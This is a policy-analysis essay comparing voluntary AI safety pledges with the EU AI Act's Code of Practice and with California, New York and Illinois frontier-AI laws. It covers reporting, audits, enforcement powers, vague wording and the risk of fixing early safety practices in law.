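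Suppose a company adopts this tier and its new model succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Under the Seoul text, the company could treat the model as below the threshold. Under the Code, it has to add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests. If the testers think they may have underestimated the model's success rate by ten percentage points, the company should treat the model as having reached the tier and apply the matching safeguards.

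The change from "intolerable" to "acceptable" may not tighten the standard in practice, because Measure 4.1 of the Code leaves each company to write its own acceptance criteria. A company could define as acceptable any risk that it would previously have called tolerable. The new wording appears stricter because some risks can be neither intolerable nor acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long recognised a middle band of risks, between intolerable and broadly acceptable, that are tolerable only if the operator reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable.

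Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed only if the risks are acceptable. This condition also has a precedent in Seoul, where the companies described a process in which they would go ahead only if they judged the remaining risks to be below their thresholds. The larger change is that a regulator now sees the company's reasoning. If the AI Office finds the company's criteria too lenient, it can challenge them, and the Commission can ultimately restrict the model under the AI Act.

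This condition is in the Code but not in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without specifying when they must hold a model back. Meta declined to sign the Code (METR, 2026), so it has not accepted Measure 4.2.

### Who reads the reports

In the sixth White House pledge, companies promised reports for users. These reports could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

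The Code's model report is mainly for the AI Office, and contains a good deal that companies would be reluctant to publish. Besides its test results, the company describes:

- the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
- the conditions under which the company's case for the model's safety would no longer hold
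- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models
- any developments that change the wider risks, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow

For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. It can file the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim version that justifies the release.

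The public is entitled to much less than the regulator. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish anything about a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company presumably decides first.

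The public now has a regulator that can read the whole report, ask for more and act on it, whereas a journalist who found a gap in a company's published report could only write about it. But the public has lost the promise of a report on every significant model, and the discussion of fairness and bias that the pledge specifically included. Outside researchers also can't easily check whether the AI Office has read a report well, because EU confidentiality rules protect what companies send it.

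The Seoul commitments were closer to the pledge on this point. The companies promised to be open with the public about how they implemented their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would still share the sensitive details with trusted actors, including their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. For nine of the sixteen companies, that was the US government, whereas under the Code they send their most detailed report to a foreign regulator.

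### The same practice in American state law

California, New York and Illinois have also made safety frameworks a legal requirement, so we can see what happens to the practice when it becomes law within the same country.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, openly builds on existing company practice. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credits major developers with having "voluntarily established" published frameworks as "an industry best practice". It adds that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature used almost the same sentence in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. This wording acknowledges company practice more directly than anything in the EU's AI Act, which refers only to "international approaches".

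SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The law does not set the thresholds or require a developer to stop when a model reaches one.

But a developer that puts such a rule in its framework is bound by it. If a Californian company published METR's hacking tier and then released the model without checking its customers' identities, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers do revise their frameworks, so the company could avoid the penalty by changing its framework first. It would then have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the justification might appear after the model was on sale.

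Under this approach, a company with a vague framework has less to breach than one with a precise framework. The Code limits this problem by requiring frameworks to be state of the art and risk tiers to be measurable. SB 53 has no equivalent minimum. However, it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban resembles the federal deception rule that already applied to broken pledges, but it carries a specific penalty.

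SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, which brings it closer to the sixth pledge than the Code is. All frontier developers must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. A European can therefore learn about a model from a report required by Californian law, even if the Code does not require a public summary. However, California does not require reports on models that fall between the EU's compute threshold and its own higher one. The Californian report also omits fairness and bias, since its risk assessments are about catastrophes.

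California's government sees little more than the public does. The main exception is a summary of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, which the developer normally files every three months and the state keeps confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law makes whistleblowing easier by protecting staff who manage the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

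New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires slightly more than California's law. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. It must also file a statement with the state identifying its owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amended version follows California's law much more closely.

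### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois' SB 315 copies most of its duties from the other two states' laws. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read documents on site and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary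 and a redacted copy of the report.

METR points out that the audit checks procedure. The auditor determines whether a company wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe, so a company with weak thresholds could pass every year. Even so, the audit provides an outside check on adherence that the European system does not require. Under that system, a signatory must usually bring in outsiders to test its model but reviews its own adherence to its framework.

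California had considered audits twice. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits and tied fines to the cost of computing power, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

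Qualified auditors may be scarce in Illinois too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the companies.

### What crossing the border adds

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
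| Framework | Full copy to the AI Office | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions, from 2028 |
| Must stop if risk is too high | Yes, for signatories of the Code | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it | Only if the company's framework requires it |
| Annual outside audit of compliance | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
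| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California has also made publishing safety frameworks and reports a legal duty, enforced by fines. The EU adds a regulator that receives the unredacted documents, a general condition for going ahead with a model, and much larger penalties. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, 600 times California's limit for a single violation.

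The border probably explains only part of this. Product safety laws like the AI Act normally require a manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it, whereas California's legislature described its aim as transparency, after the governor had rejected a tougher bill. Illinois also goes further than the EU on one point, with its audit. But Californian lawmakers were regulating a major local industry and gave up several provisions to get their bill passed. The EU's drafters made some concessions to the same companies but kept the unredacted reports and the condition for proceeding.

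The two systems are similar enough for one document to serve both. The November 2025 version of METR's template added SB 53 as a source and a section on internal-use risk reports, and it is meant to meet both California's requirements and the Code's. The state laws address the same subjects as the Code's four specified risks, except harmful manipulation. They also cover serious crimes, such as extortion or theft, that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. METR warns that it does not believe its own template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a framework can follow the rules closely and still be inadequate.

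EU rules that grew out of American company practice may also become a legal defence in the United States. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill with a similar name, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

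The state laws are also more careful about what can replace them than the White House pledge, which has a vague expiry clause. California can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois has a similar arrangement for its whole Act, and the federal rule must include comparable audits.

### Pledges that did not become duties

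The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight White House pledges, calling them "current best practices". But neither the Code nor the three state laws contain a full equivalent of the pledges to share information, research societal risks, or help address society's greatest challenges.

In the second pledge, the companies agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards and information about new dangers, including attempts to get round safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, within a week. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, mentions this kind of cooperation only in a recital, where signatories "recognise the advantages" of sharing test methods and infrastructure. Signatories may agree to share information about risks, but they do not have to.

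Under the law, this information now goes mostly to governments. A signatory must tell the AI Office about changes in the risk landscape and take account of relevant information that the office sends back, but it has no duty to warn a competitor that a new jailbreak works on both their models. Competitors may learn some of this information from anonymised annual summaries of serious incidents, which California must start publishing by January 2027, New York by 2028 and Illinois by 2029. These summaries will be too late and too general to help a company quickly fix a weakness in its safeguards.

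Competition law is one likely reason for the gap. Authorities are wary of rivals exchanging sensitive information, so a law requiring such exchanges would need to specify what companies could share and who would supervise them. Reporting to a regulator avoids most of that difficulty. But a narrow duty to pass on urgent safety warnings through a public authority seems workable, and it would serve the purpose of the second pledge better than the present arrangements.

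The seventh pledge combined research on societal risks with general promises to protect privacy and children and to empower safety teams. The Code's recitals encourage signatories to advance the state of the art in safety, and the Code lists support for outside research as one way to monitor a model after release, but neither provision creates a duty to do research. The Code is firmer than the pledge on safety teams. Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's board to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The measure covers only systemic risks, so a team working on ordinary bias or privacy problems might not benefit.

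Safety research is hard to require by law because nobody has agreed how much is enough. A law could set a minimum share of a company's research budget, but companies could relabel existing projects to meet it. The requirement to use state-of-the-art evaluations is an indirect substitute, since a company has to keep up with safety research to know what the state of the art is. But a company can meet that requirement by using other people's findings, without doing any research of its own.

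The eighth pledge, on challenges such as climate change and cancer, is the least reflected in the later rules. The Code encourages safeguards that prevent a model from helping with biological weapons without unduly weakening its use in medicine, but it does not require companies to pursue beneficial uses. California's SB 53 gives a related task to the state by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power and support beneficial AI. Even this depends on the legislature providing money.

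A regulator can order a company to avoid causing a particular harm, but it would struggle to decide whether a company had done enough good. Governments that want more cancer research usually pay for it. The companies also had commercial reasons to pursue medical and scientific uses before they made the pledge, so a legal duty might have changed little. The missing duty to share safety information is a more serious loss, because a company that discovers a new attack and doesn't disclose it can leave its competitors' users exposed.

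## How vague wording is made enforceable

Checking whether companies had kept their White House pledges required deciding what would count as keeping them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used excerpts from the text to turn the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They applied these to 16 companies, the original fifteen and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two of the researchers separately judged each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its own documents, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the excerpt describes.

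The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), and Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, part of a high score reflects what the company would have done without a pledge.

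A company that kept a promise without writing about it scored zero, the same as one that broke it. This matters because only the sixth pledge, on public reports, committed the companies to publishing anything. It matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored nothing, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defences. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent instead, but that cannot be right. Three indicators and 16 companies make 48 possible points, and the five companies that scored at all each missed at least one indicator, so the average cannot exceed 21 per cent.)

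The method can also overstate compliance. Watermarking averaged 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or images counted as having kept that pledge. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The 53 per cent is therefore best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm, and companies may have kept more or fewer.

Before discussing their scores, the two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, almost a quarter. Ambiguous wording was a core reason, according to the paper. On "protecting children", for instance, they eventually gave Meta the point for working with child protection groups, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A regulator who tried to fine companies under this wording would have the same disagreements with the companies' lawyers.

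### Rules and standards

A vaguely worded duty can still be enforced. Courts have applied the standard of "reasonable care" to drivers, doctors and manufacturers for generations. The White House pledges are similarly vague, but they give nobody the power to decide what their words mean in a particular case.

Lawyers call a duty like "drive with reasonable care" a standard, because a court decides after the event most of what the duty required. A speed limit is a rule, because the lawmaker has already decided what counts as a breach. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and people can obey them to the letter while defeating their purpose. Standards can cover unforeseen dangers, but they leave people unsure what they have to do.

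The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how often a situation comes up. Writing a good rule takes a lot of work, but the lawmaker does it only once, while a standard makes companies and courts work out the answer in every case. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar, such as driving. By that reasoning, standards suit frontier AI better, because there are few such models, they differ from one another, and the science of testing them keeps changing. But a developer that misjudges what "adequate" security means could face a very large fine, so it would want to know the meaning beforehand.

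China mostly chose rules, such as its pass mark of 90 per cent for safe answers. South Korea kept a standard for managing risk but softened its effect. Before fining a company, the regulator must issue a correction order, which specifies what the standard requires of that company. The EU put standards in the AI Act, then used the Code to make parts of them more like rules.

### How the Code narrows the Act's broad terms

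A regulator can enforce a broad standard against a company only if the standard binds companies, and many AI provisions do not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found at least one provision on assessing risks in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions it covers. But 46 per cent of these provisions, including ten in the United Kingdom, assign the task to a public authority, so a regulator cannot fine a developer for failing to do it.

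Article 55 of the AI Act avoids this problem by placing its duties on the provider, though terms such as "state of the art" and "adequate" are still broad. The Code adds detail, but it uses "as appropriate" often enough that a sceptical reader might think it had only replaced one vague term with another.

The Code requires some measures only "as appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define in their glossary as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. If one of these measures is giving outside evaluators access to the model's internal computations, a signatory that skips it has to argue that the evaluators did not need this access to assess the risk, whereas the ordinary meaning of "appropriate" would let it argue that access was inconvenient. The required argument could succeed, but it is about safety, and the AI Office can bring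 evidence against it.

Other definitions also leave less room for dispute. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks, so the office can compare a company with its competitors. Under the Code's recitals, signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a term in the Code conflicts with a definition in the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

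The company must also be able to show how it reached its decision. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk and its reasons for relying on a particular method. It can keep this material in different places but must be able to compile it if the AI Office asks. It must keep records relevant to serious incidents for at least five years. Samwald and colleagues explain that such information is often scattered and may be gone by the time anyone realises an incident has occurred, so a company has to start collecting it beforehand.

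The office can also check a company against its own framework. If the framework promises a certain safeguard at a certain level of risk, the office can check whether the safeguard was there without first deciding what every developer should do. If the company's yearly review finds failures that could happen again, the company must write a plan to prevent them. Because a weak framework is easier to follow, the review must also consider whether the framework is adequate for the models the company expects to have over the next twelve months.

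Deadlines prevent a company from saying indefinitely that the work is under way. Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 15 March that its next model will exceed the compute threshold, and plans to release the model on 1 June. It must finish its framework by 12 April, four weeks after the notification and seven weeks before the release. If it later changes the model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the new version.

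### What a signature is worth

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that providers may comply with the AI Act without signing. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. But it also considers the Code's safety chapter a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices".

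Legal commentators disagree about how much protection companies get from signing the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. In a dispute, the Commission would then have to prove that a company which followed the Code had still broken the law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* says instead that the Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request.

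The second view, that following the Code creates no presumption of compliance, is better. Article 55 allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, and mentions the presumption separately, for harmonised standards. The Code's statement that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance doesn't settle the matter, since a presumption is not conclusive either. But the EU's 2026 amendments confirm that the code on marking AI-generated content creates no presumption, and it would be odd if the older Code did. A signatory that follows every measure therefore has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find it insufficient.

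The Commission imposes fines for breaches of the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that ignores part of the Code can still argue that it met its legal duty in some other way. That argument would be awkward to make, because the signatory had told the regulator that it would comply by following the Code.

The Act gives the Code some official standing. Under Article 56(6), in the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives assess whether a code adequately covers the legal duties. They published a favourable assessment of this Code in August 2025. The Commission can also formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act does not specify what that would change. On one reading, even companies that had refused to sign the Code would then have to follow it, which would make it very close to legislation.

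For now the Commission relies on milder incentives. It has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. It may also count a company's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

### "Empowering trust and safety teams"

In the seventh White House pledge, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The pledge does not define such a team or explain what would empower it, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own test. A company passed if it explicitly identified a trust and safety team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, while OpenAI, which scored highest overall, failed. The two that passed had made trust and safety assessments part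 of their preparations for a model launch and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

The nearest match in the Code is Commitment 8. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define four responsibilities for systemic risk and allocate them across the company. The measure then describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient if it suits the risks of the company's models.

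| Responsibility | Who holds it in the arrangement that counts as sufficient |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
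| Checking that the arrangements are adequate | A party such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

This is a legal presumption that applies only to Measure 8.1, not to the Act. Companies can use a different arrangement if they can show that it also meets the measure, and small companies have simpler options. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people in these roles suitable resources.

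The Code's wording was still unclear enough for the Commission to publish a report on how to read it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report comes from DG CNECT, the department that contains the AI Office. It interprets the commitment much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, looking first at the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies the general principles of EU law that a burden should be proportionate and that a provision should have a practical effect. The report compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for companies, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

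These methods can settle questions that the pledge left open. Suppose a large developer makes its head of research the chief risk officer as well. The ordinary meaning of the text rules this out for a company that wants to rely on the presumption, because the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for activities such as research. The context supports the same reading, since the drafters left this ban out of the simpler version for small companies, which suggests that they meant it for large ones. The purpose supports it too, because an executive whose success depends on releasing a model is badly placed to monitor its risks. The developer could still try to justify its arrangement without the presumption, but it would face these three arguments.

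Some wording remains vague, such as the call for a "healthy risk culture" in Measure 8.3. The measure lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, or a policy of not retaliating against people who give the authorities evidence of a systemic risk. These are examples, so a company can comply without adopting any particular one.

Commitment 8 probably does not come from the pledge. Its four roles resemble the "three lines" model of corporate risk management, in which business managers are responsible for risks, a separate risk function monitors those risks, internal auditors check both groups, and a board oversees them all. Banks and other large companies used that model long before 2023. Commitment 8 also leaves out most of the everyday abuse, such as harassment and scams, that trust and safety teams often handle.

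A company could satisfy Commitment 8 and still fail the test for the pledge, because it may not have to publish how it has allocated these responsibilities.

### The first four months of enforcement

When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said they made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, matches the new powers to the Act's articles.

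| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and require access to it where necessary |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, including restricting or withdrawing a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, and a fine of that size could ruin a start-up. For the largest developers, the maximum could be billions of euros.

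Article 93 also allows the AI Office to open a formal dialogue with a provider before demanding changes. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. The company would still have volunteered the commitments, as it did at the White House, but it could no longer drop them at will.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected providers to have finished their preparations, including working out whether their models pose systemic risk, writing the necessary documents, appointing a representative and either signing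 the Code or complying in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives more detail on those questions, from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These subjects closely match the pledges on weights, red-teaming and reporting, but here a company has to reply. If it ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. Stan notes that the company can be fined for this even if it has committed no other breach.

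The Commission did not send the safety questions to some leading developers because it had already been in close contact with them. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. On 1 September, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

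Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further, saying that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents. By early December it had not announced a formal investigation, a restriction or a fine, so the Act's main effect on companies so far has been to require them to answer questions.

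### Is this still self-declaration?

In November 2026, civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about the Act. According to Uuk, they argued that its most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in evaluations.

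Ordinarily, the company sets its own risk tiers, chooses and runs most of the tests, selects the outside evaluators, and reviews whether it followed its own framework. The AI Office then reads the result. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan, or about two for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the EU's compute threshold, and fewer if the count missed newer models. Brando Benifei, a member of Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高.

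But self-declaration can take very different forms. A tax return is a self-declaration, and tax authorities check only a small share of returns. The system works tolerably well because lying on a return is an offence, the authority can demand the underlying records, and banks and employers also supply information. The AI Act has versions of all three safeguards. The Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are insufficient, and appoint independent experts to help.

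The AI Office has also opened three reporting channels. Anyone can use its complaint tool, companies that build products on a model can report a provider whose documents or security fall short, and people who work with a provider can report violations confidentially. A whistleblower may be the office's best chance of discovering that a company left a bad result out of its report.

Some declarations are much easier to check than others. The office could rerun many evaluations if it had access to the model and enough skilled staff. Training compute would be harder to check because the usual estimate relies on the company's own figures, so the office would need other evidence, such as bills from a cloud provider. The letter is therefore right to ask for more capacity to verify claims. Most of the necessary legal powers already exist, but people and technical methods are in short supply.

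### Pursuing a broken pledge at home

To pursue a broken White House pledge as a deceptive statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that the pledge was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it concerned something that matters to their choices. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Vague wording usually helps the company in such a case. A promise to have outsiders test a model is specific enough to be false if no outsider tested it. A phrase like "empowering trust and safety teams" probably isn't specific enough, and courts tend to dismiss such claims as puffery, meaning praise too general for a reasonable person to rely on. Even for the testing promise, the FTC would have to show that the model fell within the pledge's unclear scope and that the pledge had not expired. It might also struggle to show that ordinary customers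 knew about a promise made to the White House, unless the company had repeated it in its advertising or on its website.

| | FTC deception case | Case under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can face it | A company that made a misleading statement | Any provider within the Act's scope |
| What the authority must show | The statement was likely to mislead consumers about something important to them | The provider broke a legal duty, intentionally or negligently |
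| Effect of vague wording | Usually helps the company | The Commission interprets the duty first, and the courts can overrule it |
| Usual first sanction | An order to stop, often with years of supervision | A fine, corrective measures or limits on the model |

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can fine the company for later breaking the resulting order. In 2012, Facebook accepted an order settling charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The 2012 order turned Facebook's voluntary promises into duties with penalties, roughly as Article 93 can do with an AI developer's promises.

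State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. A company can reduce its exposure to these cases by promising less or using vaguer wording in future, but this does not reduce its duties under Article 55, which do not depend on what it has promised.

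## Whether the law fixes early practices in place

A duty that does not depend on a company's promises can also outlast the reasons for it. Most of the practices that foreign law took from AI companies were first attempts, from 2023 and 2024, at managing new risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well such practices work in the real world "remains limited". The report also describes a trend towards standardised approaches, and gives the EU's Code as an example. Governments may therefore be standardising methods before anyone knows which ones work.

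Early methods may become hard to replace. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that following the Code gives companies more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods, so a company's lawyers will prefer the methods it describes. The company then trains staff in those methods, outside evaluators build businesses around them, and all of these people have a reason to defend them later.

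Researchers might find that reading a model's internal computations reveals dangerous knowledge more reliably than questioning the model. A company that missed a danger could then say it had used an accepted method if it had kept to questioning, but if it had switched, it would have to defend the method as well as the result. A cautious company would probably run both tests, so the main effect of lock-in may be higher testing costs.

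American liability law can have a similar effect without any AI statute. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, which makes the common practice the legally safest one to follow. Wildeford also cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. The Act requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and full studies have sometimes taken more than four or five years, delaying clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

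### Four things that can get stuck

Some early choices are much easier to reverse than others.

| What could be fixed | Example in the EU's rules | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Encryption of stored model weights with at least 256-bit security | A company, if it justifies an alternative to the AI Office |
| List of risks | The Code's four specified risks | Companies can add risks, but removing one takes a new version of the Code |
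| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Institution | Safety frameworks filed with the AI Office | The drafters of a new Code, or lawmakers |

The security appendix by Samwald and colleagues lists specific tools, such as 802.1X, a method of checking devices before they join a network. Using a substitute takes more paperwork than using the listed tool, which makes companies more likely to choose the listed one. The harm is probably small, because these are ordinary security tools.

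The Code's capability tiers are a more important technical choice. A company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk, but it can replace the tiers only for risks outside the four that the Code specifies. The drafters therefore left the least room to experiment on the risks they considered most serious.

The list of risks is a compromise from July 2025. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. It finds that the result mostly covers traditional AI safety concerns and calls it a compromise "pro tem" (for the time being), but nothing in the Code makes it expire. The longer list of possible sources of risk is less dated. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that it closely fits the problems of AI agents, since it includes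 models that learn new tasks as they go or collude with each other.

A threshold can go out of date even if it was right at first. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws based on training compute rest on the assumption that developers improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reasoning models also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training compute can miss. Caputo wrote when progress from pretraining seemed to be slowing, but the argument holds even if that progress continues, as long as some important gains come from elsewhere.

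Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technology makes that necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new law. South Korea's ministry can change its figure by decree, but California's officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, starting in 2027. The EU's figure has nonetheless stayed at 10²⁵ since 2024, while the number of models above it has grown.

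The 2025 Code also lets a company claiming its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models compare its new model with one that predates the Code and never went through the full assessment. This could preserve an early mistake about what counts as safe. But if the old model loses its status as a reference, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped. The comparison also matters less each year, as new models surpass those of 2025.

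Institutions are probably the hardest to change. Safety frameworks began as one company's internal policy, and the EU's Code and three American states now require them. METR, which helped to invent these frameworks, wrote in the November 2025 version of its template that the document does not represent "our recommendations absent regulatory requirements". So METR is already helping companies produce what the law requires, although it would advise something different without those requirements. METR also doubts that the template is state of the art, which the Code requires frameworks to be.

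### Was the voluntary trial long enough?

The main reply to the lock-in worry is Wildeford's argument that a voluntary trial shows whether a rule is workable. Lawmakers who wait for perfect methods may have no rules in place when the danger arrives, while lawmakers who invent methods themselves may require something impossible.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that the EU drew on practices companies already described. Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages matching the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

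This makes it hard to argue that the draft was unfamiliar to the industry. But five companies is less than half the sample, and the five may differ from measure to measure, so possibly no single company was doing most of what the draft required. A relevant passage can also be weaker than the measure it matches, or describe something the company never did. Stelling and colleagues say their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. They also used the third draft, and the drafters changed some measures before publishing the final Code.

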